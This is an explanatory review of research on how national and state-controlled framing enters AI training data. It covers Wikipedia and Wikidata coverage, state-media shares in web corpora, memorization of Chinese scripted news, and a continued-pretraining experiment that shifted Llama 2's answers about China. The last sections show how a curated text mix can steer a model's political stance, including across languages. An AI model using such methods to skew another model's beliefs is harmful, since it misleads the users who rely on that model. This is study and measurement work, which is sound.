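| Chinese | 22% | 10% | 67% | 17% | 6% | 76% |

The country most associated with each language ranked first by a wide margin. Leaders followed the same pattern except in English, where Vladimir Putin ranked above Donald Trump.

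Ermann and colleagues do not interpret this as support for Putin. In a separate contest between Putin and Trump, the English articles on Emmanuel Macron, Friedrich Merz and Keir Starmer all leaned towards Putin compared with the edition's average. The researchers explain that the model measures how strongly articles are connected, not whether the connection is friendly or hostile. Xi Jinping's 67 percent in the Chinese edition is equally hard to interpret as approval, because people outside mainland China write most of it.

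The results for countries could still reflect a limited national framing. In articles on the same historical subject, Russian editors may link to Russia where English editors link to the United States. But the Russian edition probably also has many more articles on Russian towns, rivers and footballers, which add links to Russia. Ermann and colleagues used every article in each edition, which mixes the two effects. Running the model only on articles that all three editions share would help to separate them.

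Either effect could reach a language model. Developers usually remove link addresses from training text but keep the linked words, so Russian articles in the training data would still mention Russia more often. The language model would also learn from the sentences around those words, which the network model does not include.

### Whom Wikidata covers

Ford and Iliadis point out in *Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure* that companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft retrieve facts from Wikidata, so choices made there can spread well beyond Wikipedia. Its coverage of people is very uneven. In the August 2026 data that Kronk analysed, Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53 percent of citizenship statements but 14 percent of the world's population. Only 38 percent of the people in the data had a citizenship statement, so the true imbalance could be larger or smaller.

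The efforts of particular volunteers or institutions may explain some of the oddities. Czech speakers are about 0.15 percent of the world's population, yet Kronk found Czech in 7.4 percent of the records of which languages people speak or write, and Hindi in only 0.17 percent. A batch of well-catalogued Czech authors would be enough to produce the high Czech share, so it probably doesn't reflect a Czech view of the world.

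There is much less evidence on religion, which Kronk did not measure. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 publications on gaps in Wikidata and grouped the gaps by gender, race, wealth, occupation, citizenship, culture, language and date, but not by religion.

Their review also separates gaps that Wikidata's editors create from gaps that already exist in the world or in the sources. If a country has elected few women to the European Parliament, Wikidata will list few of them, and editors cannot fix that. One study in the review found that Western artists had about four times as many recorded facts as non-Western artists, and Western artworks had nine times as many as non-Western artworks. Ripoll and colleagues attribute this gap to the editors because it does not match the number or importance of the artists. This is a gap in coverage, and counting facts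 does not show whether editors describe the artists' work differently.

### How link prediction turns counts into associations

Coverage can affect what a system concludes about people, because developers use knowledge graphs to guess missing facts. This is called link prediction. The software first learns a knowledge graph embedding, which gives every person, profession and relation a list of numbers. One common method, TransE, scores a possible fact as

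s = (h + r) · t

where h stands for the person, r for a relation such as "has profession", and t for the profession. Training adjusts the numbers so that true facts score higher than randomly altered ones.

Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, tested what such embeddings had learned from Wikidata. They shifted a person's numbers slightly so that the model considered the person more likely to be Catholic and less likely to be Muslim. Then they checked which professions had become more likely. If c and m are the lists for Catholicism and Islam, the shift is α(c − m), where α is a small step, and the score for a profession p changes by

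α(c − m) · p

With TransE, the person's numbers cancel out, so the result is the same for everyone. For example, if c = (1, 0), m = (0, 1) and p = (0.8, 0.3) for the profession of editor, then (c − m) · p = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. This is positive, so the model associates editors with Catholicism.

The table gives some of the professions that leaned most strongly each way, with the number of people Wikidata recorded in each group.

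| Profession | Leaned towards | Catholics | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic priest | Catholicism | 26,860 | 0 |
| Editor | Catholicism | 117 | 18 |
| Literary critic | Catholicism | 100 | 55 |
| Imam | Islam | 0 | 173 |
| Human rights activist | Islam | 42 | 59 |
| Model | Islam | 37 | 240 |
| Terrorist | Islam | 1 | 37 |

Unlike priests and imams, terrorists do not belong to one religion by definition. The 38 people in that row are only those for whom someone recorded both a religion and the occupation "terrorist". If volunteers tend to record religion when they think it explains an attack, attackers from other backgrounds would be missing from the count. That would be framing through the choice of facts, but Fisher and colleagues did not test for it. The embedding turns those few dozen entries into a general association. A fact-checking system that relied on it might be more likely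 to accept a false accusation of terrorism against a Muslim than against a Catholic.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that embeddings can contain associations that raw counts miss. For example, the model associated the profession of publisher with Jewish rather than African American people, even though Wikidata listed 16 Jewish and 18 African American publishers. But Wikidata listed 1,588 people as Jewish and 16,280 as African American, so publishers made up about 1 percent of the first group and 0.1 percent of the second. The embedding may have learned this difference in rates.

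In a comparison of nationalities, the model associated abolitionists with the United States rather than the United Kingdom. Wikidata had 81 American abolitionists and 2 British ones, despite Britain's large anti-slavery movement. One possible reason is that Wikidata has separate entries for earlier forms of the British state, so a campaigner from 1800 may not count as a citizen of the United Kingdom. If so, the apparent American slant results from how Wikidata records citizenship.

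### The Global North and the Global South

Link prediction also works differently across countries. Das, Karnam and colleagues (2025), in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, studied 20 countries and the Arabian Peninsula. For each occupation, they hid half of the relevant records, trained embeddings on the rest, and used a classifier to predict the hidden occupations. An occupation counted as male-biased if the classifier was more accurate for the men who held it than for the women. They used the same test to compare younger and older people.

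They then described each country by how many of its occupations fell into each category and grouped similar countries. With four embedding methods, the groups roughly matched the Global North and the Global South, shorthand for richer and poorer countries. For example, artists and diplomats tended to be male-biased in the North and female-biased in the South. The researchers suggest this reflects real differences in the work men and women do.

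The method may partly sort countries by how thoroughly Wikidata covers them, which would be a simpler explanation for the groups than the economic one. The groups depend on numbers of occupations, not shares, so a country with more recorded occupations will have higher totals in most categories. Some of the groupings fit this explanation better than the economic one. For example, one embedding method put New Zealand, South Korea and Israel with Nigeria and India, and Brazil with the United States. The study also covers only gender and age, so it is at most indirect evidence about politics or religion.

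DBpedia has a separate graph for each Wikipedia edition, which allows a cleaner comparison. In *Bias in Knowledge Graphs*, Voit and Paulheim (2021) built five versions of a film recommender that differed only in which language's graph they used (English, German, French, Italian or Russian). All five graphs contained the same 1,918 films, so missing films could not explain any difference between the recommenders.

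The recommendations differed significantly, but not in the way the researchers had expected. German films made up 1.2 percent of recommendations from the German graph and 3.4 percent from the English one. French films had their highest share with the Russian graph. The facts editors record about a film can therefore change what a system recommends without producing a simple preference for domestic films.

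### Contentious names for peoples and cultures

Names show framing more directly than counts do. Wikidata can record the same group of people under a neutral name or an insulting one without changing the other facts in the entry. Nesterov, Hollink and van Ossenbruggen (2023), in *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used*, searched Wikidata and three other datasets for 75 English and 82 Dutch terms that heritage professionals had identified as contentious.

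A plain search for the terms overstates the problem. It found them in 84,261 English main labels, the names displayed at the top of Wikidata entries. More than 8,500 of these were archival records with names such as "1st US Colored Infantry", the historical name of a Civil War regiment. The researchers therefore used software to pick out the entries most likely to use each term in its contentious sense. They checked 240 of the selected entries across the four datasets and found that 72 percent used the term in that sense.

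Among the selected Wikidata entries, 657 had a contentious term, such as "Eskimo" or "Hottentot", in the main label. Only 21 of these had any sign that the term was offensive, outdated or disputed. Even allowing for the software's mistakes, warnings were rare. The study covers only English and Dutch and does not systematically compare them, so it shows that Wikidata's labels can convey a judgement but not how that judgement varies between countries.

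Volunteers argue over these names. After Nesterov and colleagues collected their data in January 2023, someone changed the main label "Berbers" to "Amazigh", the name many of these people now use. Another entry's label changed from "enslaved person" to "slave", which is on the list of contentious terms.

Wikidata also has ways to record disagreement. *Semi-automatic Assessment of Multiple Viewpoint Representation in Wikidata* (2026) examines several, including properties that mark a dispute, rankings of competing statements, and multiple values in a field that normally takes one. For instance, the entry for a disputed territory could list two countries. A chatbot that looks up only the main label or the top-ranked value would miss the disagreement.

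## Counting national and state-published text in web training data

Most of a training corpus consists of ordinary web pages, far too many to compare concept by concept, so researchers have counted the pages most likely to carry a national framing, mainly those that governments publish or influence. They can identify these pages by web address, which shows who published them, or by wording that matches known government texts. For Chinese, matching by wording finds about eight times as much state text as matching by address.

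### Matching addresses to a register of state outlets

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* introduces WorldStateMedia, a dataset built from the English FineWeb and the multilingual FineWeb2. The researchers started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates state and public media companies by their funding, ownership and editorial control. A language model suggested web addresses for each company's newspapers, channels and news agencies, and the researchers checked these by hand. They then extracted every page from a matching address and left out countries and languages with very few pages.

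This produced 118 million pages from 136 countries in 114 languages. About 79 million are in English, but these come from only 21 million distinct URLs, because FineWeb keeps repeats of the same page from different crawls.

State media made up 0.36 percent of English web pages in 2013. Their share rose to about 0.6 percent in early 2017 and fell to 0.19 percent by mid-2025. US outlets have the most English pages (15.7 million), followed by Russian (8.3 million), Australian (6.7 million) and British outlets (6.4 million). In other languages, Russian outlets have the most pages (6.2 million), followed by Turkish outlets (3.4 million). These numbers reflect what the crawls collected, not what people read or watch. Countries such as India, whose state media are mainly radio and television, are underrepresented or missing.

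The share is much higher in some small languages. The table also shows how much of each language's state media comes from controlled outlets. The researchers merged the database's seven ratings into two, controlled and independent, and the BBC counts as independent.

| Language | Pages from state media | Of those, from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
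| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Some of the remaining state media pages come from outlets with no rating, so they can't all be counted as independent. In Uyghur, none of the pages come from an outlet rated independent.

A language can have a high share without one government dominating it. Chinese state outlets and the US-funded Radio Free Asia both publish in Uyghur and count as controlled, but they describe China's treatment of Uyghurs very differently. The Uyghur figure covers only about 30,000 pages, and the published table does not break them down by country.

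Hausa has the opposite problem. It has about 40,000 state media pages, but Nigeria, where most Hausa speakers live, has only 323 in all languages other than English. Most of the Hausa pages probably come from foreign public broadcasters such as the BBC, so a model could learn about Nigerian politics in Hausa from articles written for a British broadcaster.

### Why the controlled share rose

The share of English state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, but growth in government propaganda does not explain most of the later increase.

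The first jump came in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. The controlled share then stayed at roughly 60 to 70 percent for several years. In the second jump, independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less. The researchers attribute this to independent publishers blocking web crawlers, a likely but unconfirmed explanation that they inferred from the page counts. They date the second jump to late 2024, but their figures for individual crawls show the controlled share rising from about 70 percent at the end of 2023 to 81 percent in early 2024 and passing 90 percent in spring 2025.

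Multiplying the two percentages gives each group's share of all English pages, which shows the effect more clearly. Controlled outlets accounted for about 0.14 percent of English pages in 2013 (0.36 × 0.39) and 0.18 percent in 2025 (0.19 × 0.93). The 2025 share is only about half what it was in early 2017. Independent outlets fell from about 0.22 percent in 2013 to 0.01 percent in 2025. A developer who trains on recent crawls therefore gets about as much controlled state media as in 2013, but almost no BBC or Australian public broadcasting to balance it.

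The result also depends on which year's ratings are used. The researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year, although outlets can gain or lose independence. This matters most for the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe and has about 9.2 million English pages in the dataset, more than all Russian outlets combined. State Media Monitor moved it from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises, from 33 to 82 percent. The 93 percent figure includes many American articles from years when State Media Monitor would have rated their publisher independent.

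### How Russian and Ukrainian outlets describe the same events

State control alone does not prove that an outlet's articles have a national framing, so the same researchers compared what controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine published. They used language models to break 269,001 articles into factual statements that make sense on their own, then grouped statements with similar embeddings into topics.

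The English-language comparison includes 215,984 articles from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics contain only Russian statements. Russian outlets covered world affairs such as the Libyan civil war, while Ukrainian outlets wrote mainly about Ukraine. On most topics related to Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99 percent of the statements. This is mostly because there are more Russian articles, but a model trained on these pages would still be exposed to the Russian account of Crimea far more often.

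The articles in Russian and Ukrainian are closer in number (31,000 and 17,951), and 236 of their 247 topics contain statements from both sides, but the emphasis still differs. Russian outlets supplied 96 percent of the statements about the bridge that Russia built to Crimea, while Ukrainian outlets supplied 68 percent of those about the Mejlis, a representative body of the Crimean Tatars that Russia has banned.

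Differences in emphasis could reflect gaps in coverage, but Russian and Ukrainian outlets also describe the same events differently. In November 2018, for example, Russia seized three Ukrainian vessels in the Kerch Strait. Russian outlets reported that the vessels had illegally crossed Russia's border, while Ukrainian outlets reported that Russian ships had fired on them and captured their crews. In a Russian article, Crimea "rejoined Russia", while in a Ukrainian one, Russia "annexed" it. The accounts agree on much of what happened but disagree on who was in the wrong, so these are differences in framing.

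To find out which features best separate the two sides, the researchers used a method called Information Pursuit on the English articles about Crimea. It tries to guess which country an article came from by asking yes-or-no questions. At each step, it picks the question expected to leave the least uncertainty, measured as entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the estimated probability of each country. If Russia and Ukraine are equally likely, H is 1. If an answer makes one of them 90 percent likely, H falls to about 0.47.

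The method most often selected the question of whether the article describes Crimea as part of Russia, using it for 93.9 percent of the sampled articles. This is fairly convincing evidence that the two sides' articles frame the territory differently. But the method could choose only from 19 questions, all written by a language model, so it would miss any difference those questions did not cover.

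The Ukrainian side also depends on very few outlets. Almost all of its English articles come from one news agency, Ukrinform, and its other articles come from two newspapers. The comparison leaves out Ukraine's independent state outlets, which published 76 percent of the country's non-English pages in the dataset, so it compares the two governments' accounts more than the two countries'.

### Matching the wording of government texts

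Searching by web address misses government text that other websites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for the text itself. They studied China, where the central government sends articles to newspapers to print.

Waight and colleagues needed a large sample of text that the Chinese government had written or selected. Their first source was 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had identified as scripted news, meaning articles printed from a government text. Both party and commercial newspapers printed such articles. The second source was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers call all of this state-coordinated media.

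They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX. To do so, they listed every sequence of five consecutive words in each text and measured how far the lists overlapped. If no sequence occurs twice in the same text, the measure is

similarity = s / √(n × m)

where n and m are the numbers of sequences in the two texts and s is the number they share. For example, suppose a news article has 100 sequences and a web page has 400. If they share 40, the similarity is 40 / √40,000 = 0.2. Waight and colleagues counted any document that scored at least 0.2 as a match, so a long page can match an article if it contains a substantial part of it.

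Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that in 86 percent of cases one text had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other assistant put the figure at 95 percent. Some of the weakest matches are therefore probably accidental.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. State-coordinated wording is therefore most common on the subjects where the government most wants to control what people read.

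The assistants found that typical matches shared only some passages with a government article rather than reprinting it, and that many of the web pages mixed unrelated content. The ten websites with the most matches together supplied only about 0.7 percent of the total. They include the state news agency Xinhua, but also a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction.

Waight and colleagues suggest that official wording gets into the corpus in two ways. Sometimes the crawl copies pages from an outlet that had to print the government's text. More often, they think, official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet until people use them without being told to. A match is therefore good evidence of official wording, but weaker evidence that the government wrote the page.

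### Why the Chinese counts differ

The share of Chinese text that comes from the state depends heavily on what researchers count.

| What researchers counted | Corpus | Share of Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pages from state media outlets of any country | FineWeb2 | 0.2% |
| Documents that match state-coordinated text | CulturaX | 1.64% |
| Pages from mainland government and court websites | CulturaX | 1.65% |
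| Pages from known mainland government or news websites | CulturaX | 7.64% |
| Pages from Wikipedia | CulturaX | 0.04% |

The first figure comes from WorldStateMedia and the others from Waight and colleagues. The first two differ mainly because text is copied to other websites. Only 12.2 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news website, so a search by address would miss most of them. Matched documents from these websites make up about 0.2 percent of the corpus (1.64 percent × 0.122), which happens to equal the WorldStateMedia figure, although the two lists of websites are different.

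The measured share of state text also depends on what counts as a state source. State Media Monitor lists media companies, so it leaves out ministries, courts and city governments. Waight and colleagues found that government websites like these supply 1.65 percent of Chinese documents, about eight times the WorldStateMedia figure for state media. The 7.64 percent figure is a poor measure of state text because it includes commercial news sites.

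Some Chinese-language state media also comes from outside China. WorldStateMedia contains 419,000 pages from China's outlets in languages other than English. Even if all of them were in Chinese, they would make up less than 0.07 percent of the 636 million Chinese pages in FineWeb2. Much of the 0.2 percent must therefore come from places such as Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan, whose outlets often frame Chinese politics differently from Beijing's.

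The comparison with Wikipedia also depends on the method. Counted by web address, government websites supply about 41 times as many Chinese documents as Wikipedia. When Waight and colleagues instead searched for wording copied from Wikipedia, they found it in 0.13 percent of documents, which makes state-coordinated text about 12 times as common. The second comparison is fairer because it applies the same method to both sources and uses collections of roughly similar size.

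### Whether commercial models have memorized state text

Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues used a memorization test to look for state-coordinated text in it. Language models sometimes reproduce passages that appeared often in their training data, so if a model can finish a distinctive sentence word for word, that sentence was probably in the data.

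Waight and colleagues used a statistical model to select 1,000 sequences of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text. They selected another 1,000 that are typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of a sequence and asked it to continue, with its settings adjusted so that it always chose the most probable next token. They then compared the result with the real ending:

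distance = edits / length of the longer text

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. If both texts have 20 characters and turning one into the other takes seven edits, the distance is 0.35. They counted anything below 0.4 as memorized.

The test covered five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3. They completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. Waight and colleagues deliberately chose phrases that occur very often, so these rates do not mean that the models had memorized up to a tenth of Chinese state media.

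Waight and colleagues estimated that the state-coordinated phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones. This weakens the objection that models can complete official slogans because such slogans are easy to predict, but it does not show that the models learned the phrases from state media. A model could learn to complete a phrase about "Xi Jinping Thought" from foreign news reports or even from critics of the government.

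They also ran a harder test with three-sentence passages chosen at random from 6,499 scripted articles, each printed by at least thirty newspapers on a single day. The five models produced 50 matches in total. Claude 3 Opus produced the most, 26, or 0.4 percent of the passages. In one case it exactly reproduced a passage about training legal officials to be loyal to the party, the country, the people and the law.

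Some of the 50 matches are less convincing than others. One passage describes the launch of a cargo spacecraft in 2017, and its second half repeats its first almost word for word, so a model could have copied the prompt. Others come from Xi's telegrams of condolence after disasters, which use the same formula each time. Still, the longer matches make it likely that some of these models trained on scripted articles and not only on the slogans in them.

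The same team later tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Memorization Evidence*, the page that presents the results, reports that newer and larger models had higher memorization rates. This agrees with earlier research showing that memorization grows with model size.

The increase is hard to measure precisely because the newer models had some advantages in the test. They were told to continue the text without commentary, and they could write up to 256 tokens, while the older models could write only 64. The team also changed the scoring for all the models to look for the real ending anywhere in an answer, which gives longer answers more chances to match. It would be easy to remove this doubt by running the newer models and any older ones still available under identical conditions.

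### What Arabic text is about

Counting state text does not answer the more basic question of whose culture a language's web pages describe. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) investigated this for Arabic. They collected 20,368 names of people, foods, drinks, clothes, cities, authors, sports clubs and places of worship, and labelled each as Arab or Western. They also took 628 sentences from social media and removed a name from each. In one, the writer describes being moved by a recitation of the Quran while praying at night in a place whose missing name would fit a mosque but not a church.

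They used these sentences to compare six Arabic corpora. For each corpus, they trained an n-gram model, which predicts a word from how often it follows the few words before it, and tested how well the model filled the gaps. An n-gram model is built only from word counts in its own corpus, so any preference for Western names must come from that corpus, not from other languages or post-training.

Naous and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia may be a poor basis for a culturally aware Arabic model unless developers adjust how they use it. They suggest that the amount of Western content in Arabic corpora is a major reason models favour Western names even when writing in Arabic.

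Their list of cities may show how this happens. Of the places with Arabic labels that they took from Wikidata, about 9,500 are in North America, 1,500 in Europe and only 1,000 in the Arab world. Arabic text drawn from sources with similar coverage would mention North American places more often than Arab ones.

This is mainly evidence of uneven coverage. An Arabic article about an American city can present any view of the United States, and an n-gram model detects only which names occur in which contexts. The label "Arab" also combines many countries. But the test shows that the share of Arabic in a corpus is a poor measure of how much the corpus reflects life in Arab countries.

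### Why presence is not influence

A small share of a corpus can matter a great deal on a narrow subject. State media make up 0.2 percent of recent English pages, but probably much more of the English text on Turkmen politics, since few others write about it. Conversely, a model may be trained on thousands of Russian articles stating that Crimea rejoined Russia and still describe an annexation, because many other sources in its corpus do.

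Developers may also add licensed news that no public crawl contains, and neither of the two large audits examined post-training data.

Counts also miss the effects of censorship. Chinese censors delete critical articles, and many writers avoid forbidden subjects. If a model's training data contains little criticism of a leader in Chinese, its answers may be favourable even if the data contains no scripted articles. Removing every document that matches state-coordinated text would leave this imbalance in place.

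To measure influence, researchers have to change the text a model receives and see whether its answers change. Waight and colleagues trained a model further on scripted news, and WorldStateMedia gave models state media articles to consult.

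## Experiments that change what a model learns from or reads

Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to test how text influences a model. Some have trained copies of one model on different texts, which tests inheritance directly. Others have changed the documents a model can look up while answering, without retraining it.

### Word embeddings from two Chinese encyclopedias

Before ChatGPT's release, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared word embeddings trained on Chinese Wikipedia with embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia run by the Chinese search company Baidu. In 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, so developers had good reason to train on it.

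Baidu reviews every edit before publishing it and requires editors to register their real names. On sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders, editors may cite only government outlets like Xinhua. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry called "June Fourth Movement", a name for the 1989 protests that the army crushed around Tiananmen Square, the site returned an error.

Another team had already used Word2Vec to train embeddings on each encyclopedia. Each word's embedding is a list of 300 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Because the algorithm was the same for both encyclopedias, systematic differences between the two sets of embeddings must come from the text.

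Yang and Roberts measured these differences with an association score, which shows whether a word is closer to positive words or to negative ones:

score(t) = average of cos(t, p) − average of cos(t, q)

Here t is the word of interest, p is each positive word (such as "stability") and q is each negative word (such as "chaos"). Cos is cosine similarity, or 1 minus the cosine distance, which is higher for words with more similar lists.

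For example, suppose each word has only two numbers, with "stability" at (1, 0) and "chaos" at (0, 1) in both sets. If "democracy" is at (0.6, 0.8) in the Baidu Baike set, its score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so it is closer to "chaos". If it is at (0.8, 0.6) in the Wikipedia set, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so it is closer to "stability".

A single word can be a fluke, so the researchers used a group of related words for most concepts. They then calculated an effect size:

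effect = (average Baidu Baike score − average Wikipedia score) / standard deviation of the scores

If the averages for a group of democracy words were −0.2 and +0.2, and the standard deviation was 0.5, the effect would be −0.4 / 0.5 = −0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The test used two lists of positive and negative words. The first came from research on Chinese propaganda, which presents China's system as stable and prosperous and Western democracies as chaotic and declining. The second was a general dictionary of words of praise and criticism. In the table, a negative number means Baidu Baike is less favourable than Wikipedia, and asterisks mark p-values of 0.05 or less.

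| Concept | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62* | +0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50* | −0.56* |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33* |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66* | −0.09 |
| People the Communist Party denounces | −0.91* | +0.50 |
| Social control | +0.70* | +0.68* |
| Surveillance | +0.09 | +0.73* |
| The Communist Party | +1.05* | +1.39* |
| Historical events involving the party | +0.14 | +0.27* |
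| People the party praises | +0.59* | +1.17* |

The results for the party, the people it praises, social control and democracy hold with both lists. But in Baidu Baike, words for freedom are closer only to words for chaos and decline, not to negative words in general, as one would expect if the text reflected the party's particular argument about freedom rather than a general dislike of it.

The results for people the party denounces point in opposite directions. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little text about them to produce reliable embeddings, which would make its framing of them hard to measure. Chinese Wikipedia had more links than Baidu Baike to two-thirds of the 18 people they checked, despite being far smaller.

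Yang and Roberts also compared embeddings trained on Wikipedia with embeddings trained on the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. They found that, on these subjects, the other user-written encyclopedia differed from Wikipedia about as much as the newspaper did.

The experiment does not establish that censorship caused the differences, because the two encyclopedias also have different editors, and most of Chinese Wikipedia's editors live outside the mainland. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot separate these influences, partly because censorship also affects who becomes an editor and what those editors know. But the embeddings would have inherited a framing from their text whether it came from censors or from the editors' own views.

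### From word associations to judgements about headlines

Yang and Roberts then tested whether these associations affect a practical task. They trained programs to classify news headlines as positive or negative, using about 5,000 headlines that people had labelled. Each program had two versions, which differed only in whether their embeddings came from Baidu Baike or from Wikipedia. They tested both versions on about 12,600 other headlines, chosen because they included words from the concepts in the table.

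The two versions were almost equally accurate. With the best of the three types of program, a neural network called TextCNN, the Baidu Baike version scored 82.8 percent and the Wikipedia version 81.6 percent. But they made different mistakes. The Baidu Baike versions tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and collective action more negatively than the Wikipedia versions did, and headlines about people the party praises more positively.

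For example, in one headline Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. People and a program with Wikipedia embeddings labelled it positive, but the same program with Baidu Baike embeddings labelled it negative. The Wikipedia version made mistakes in the other direction. It labelled a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture as positive, while people and the Baidu Baike version labelled it negative. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this difference, because the errors roughly cancel out.

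Not all of the associations carried over to the task. The Communist Party had the largest difference in the embeddings but no clear difference in the headline test. The effect for freedom also shrank from −0.13 with the simplest program to −0.04 with TextCNN, possibly because a stronger program learns more from the labelled headlines and depends less on the associations it started with. Post-training might weaken the framings in a large language model in a similar way.

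### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

Waight and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a model that can answer questions. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose parameters anyone can download, because the ideal experiment, training many large models from scratch on different mixes of text, was too expensive. The model had previously seen very little Chinese text, and probably almost no Chinese state media.

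They prepared three sets of Chinese documents, each with 41,517 items:

- Scripted news from Chinese newspapers.
- Other articles from state-controlled media. The researchers matched each one to a scripted article by broad topic, year and length.
- Web pages from CulturaX of similar length. The researchers first removed pages that shared much wording with state-coordinated media.

They trained a separate copy of the model on each set, with the matched news articles in the same order. To save computing time they used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters as they are and learns a small correction to each table of them:

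W′ = W + BA

Here W is an original table, and B and A are two much thinner ones. A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million numbers. With a width of 32, as in the main experiment, B and A together hold only 320,000.

Each copy trained on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, which is more than the number of documents, so some documents must have supplied several examples. The researchers saved a version of the model after every 6,400 examples. They then gave every version the same short post-training on 6,706 mostly English instructions so that it could answer questions. This included the base model, which had no training on the extra Chinese text.

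The test consisted of 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o judged whether the base model's answer or the further-trained model's answer was more favourable to China. The further-trained model's win rate is the share of its answers that GPT-4o chose, and 50 percent means no difference.

After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the win rate was almost 80 percent. With 144 questions, the margin of error from the choice of questions is about 7 percentage points either way. That margin does not include how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

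A win rate measures how often answers become more favourable, not by how much, so a slight change in tone across most answers could produce a win rate of 80 percent. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own as positive about China or not. Scripted news again increased the share of positive answers more than the other two sets.

Some of the changes were large. The table summarises how four versions answered two of the questions, with the further-trained models at 64,000 examples.

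| Extra training | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds power | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that reflects "people's democracy" | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
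| Web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |

The last answer is wrong about a basic fact, since no party can compete with the Communist Party for power. Llama 2 was weak in Chinese, so some of its answers may reflect that weakness more than any framing. The pattern across all 144 answers is therefore more informative than any single answer.

### Why scripted news had the largest effect

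All three sets made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The other state-controlled articles covered similar topics in the same years, so the extra effect is unlikely to come from Chinese news in general.

Waight and colleagues suggest that text influences a model more when it repeats key ideas in consistent wording, as scripted articles do. But their topic categories were broad, such as "local politics" or "business and finance". If scripted articles within a category praised national leaders more often, the subject matter could explain part of the difference in influence. Matching articles on the people and institutions they mention would help rule this out.

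The web pages also made the answers somewhat more favourable, even though they came from ordinary websites and had little overlap with state-coordinated media. The model may have inherited a framing common across the Chinese web, where censors remove much of the criticism. Another possible explanation is that training on any Chinese text changes how the model writes in Chinese, and GPT-4o rated the new style as more favourable. Answers about other countries changed much less, which makes a general shift towards praise less likely.

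### How the effect reached other languages

The researchers asked the model the same questions in seven other languages. After training on scripted news, its answers became more favourable in all of the most closely related writing systems. The effect was strongest in Japanese and in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and weaker in Korean. English answers also became more favourable, but less than Chinese answers did.

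Waight and colleagues attribute this to shared tokens. For example, Japanese and simplified Chinese use the same characters for "China", so training on Chinese sentences also changes how the model continues Japanese ones. The effect was weaker in Vietnamese than in Japanese, which fits this explanation because Vietnamese has borrowed many words from Chinese but writes them in the Latin alphabet.

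This supports the idea that models keep a framing mainly in the language they learned it in, but also shows that a framing can affect answers in other languages. Someone asking about China in Japanese could get an answer influenced by Chinese government text, even if no Japanese source in the training data agreed with that text.

### How far this resembles real training

Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model, and again found more favourable answers about China and some effect in other languages. Reducing the LoRA rank to 8 changed the results little.

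But commercial training differs in ways that probably make the effect smaller:

- **Dilution.** Every document in the extra training was scripted news, whereas state-coordinated wording appears in only 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. Llama 2 had so little other Chinese text that scripted news could easily dominate what it knew about Chinese politics.
- **Order.** The model saw the scripted news last. Later text tends to influence a model more, because new training partly overwrites what it learned before. Developers normally mix their sources together.
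- **Post-training.** When the researchers translated the 6,706 instructions into Chinese, the effect of all three sets became weaker. Commercial developers do far more post-training than this, often in many languages.

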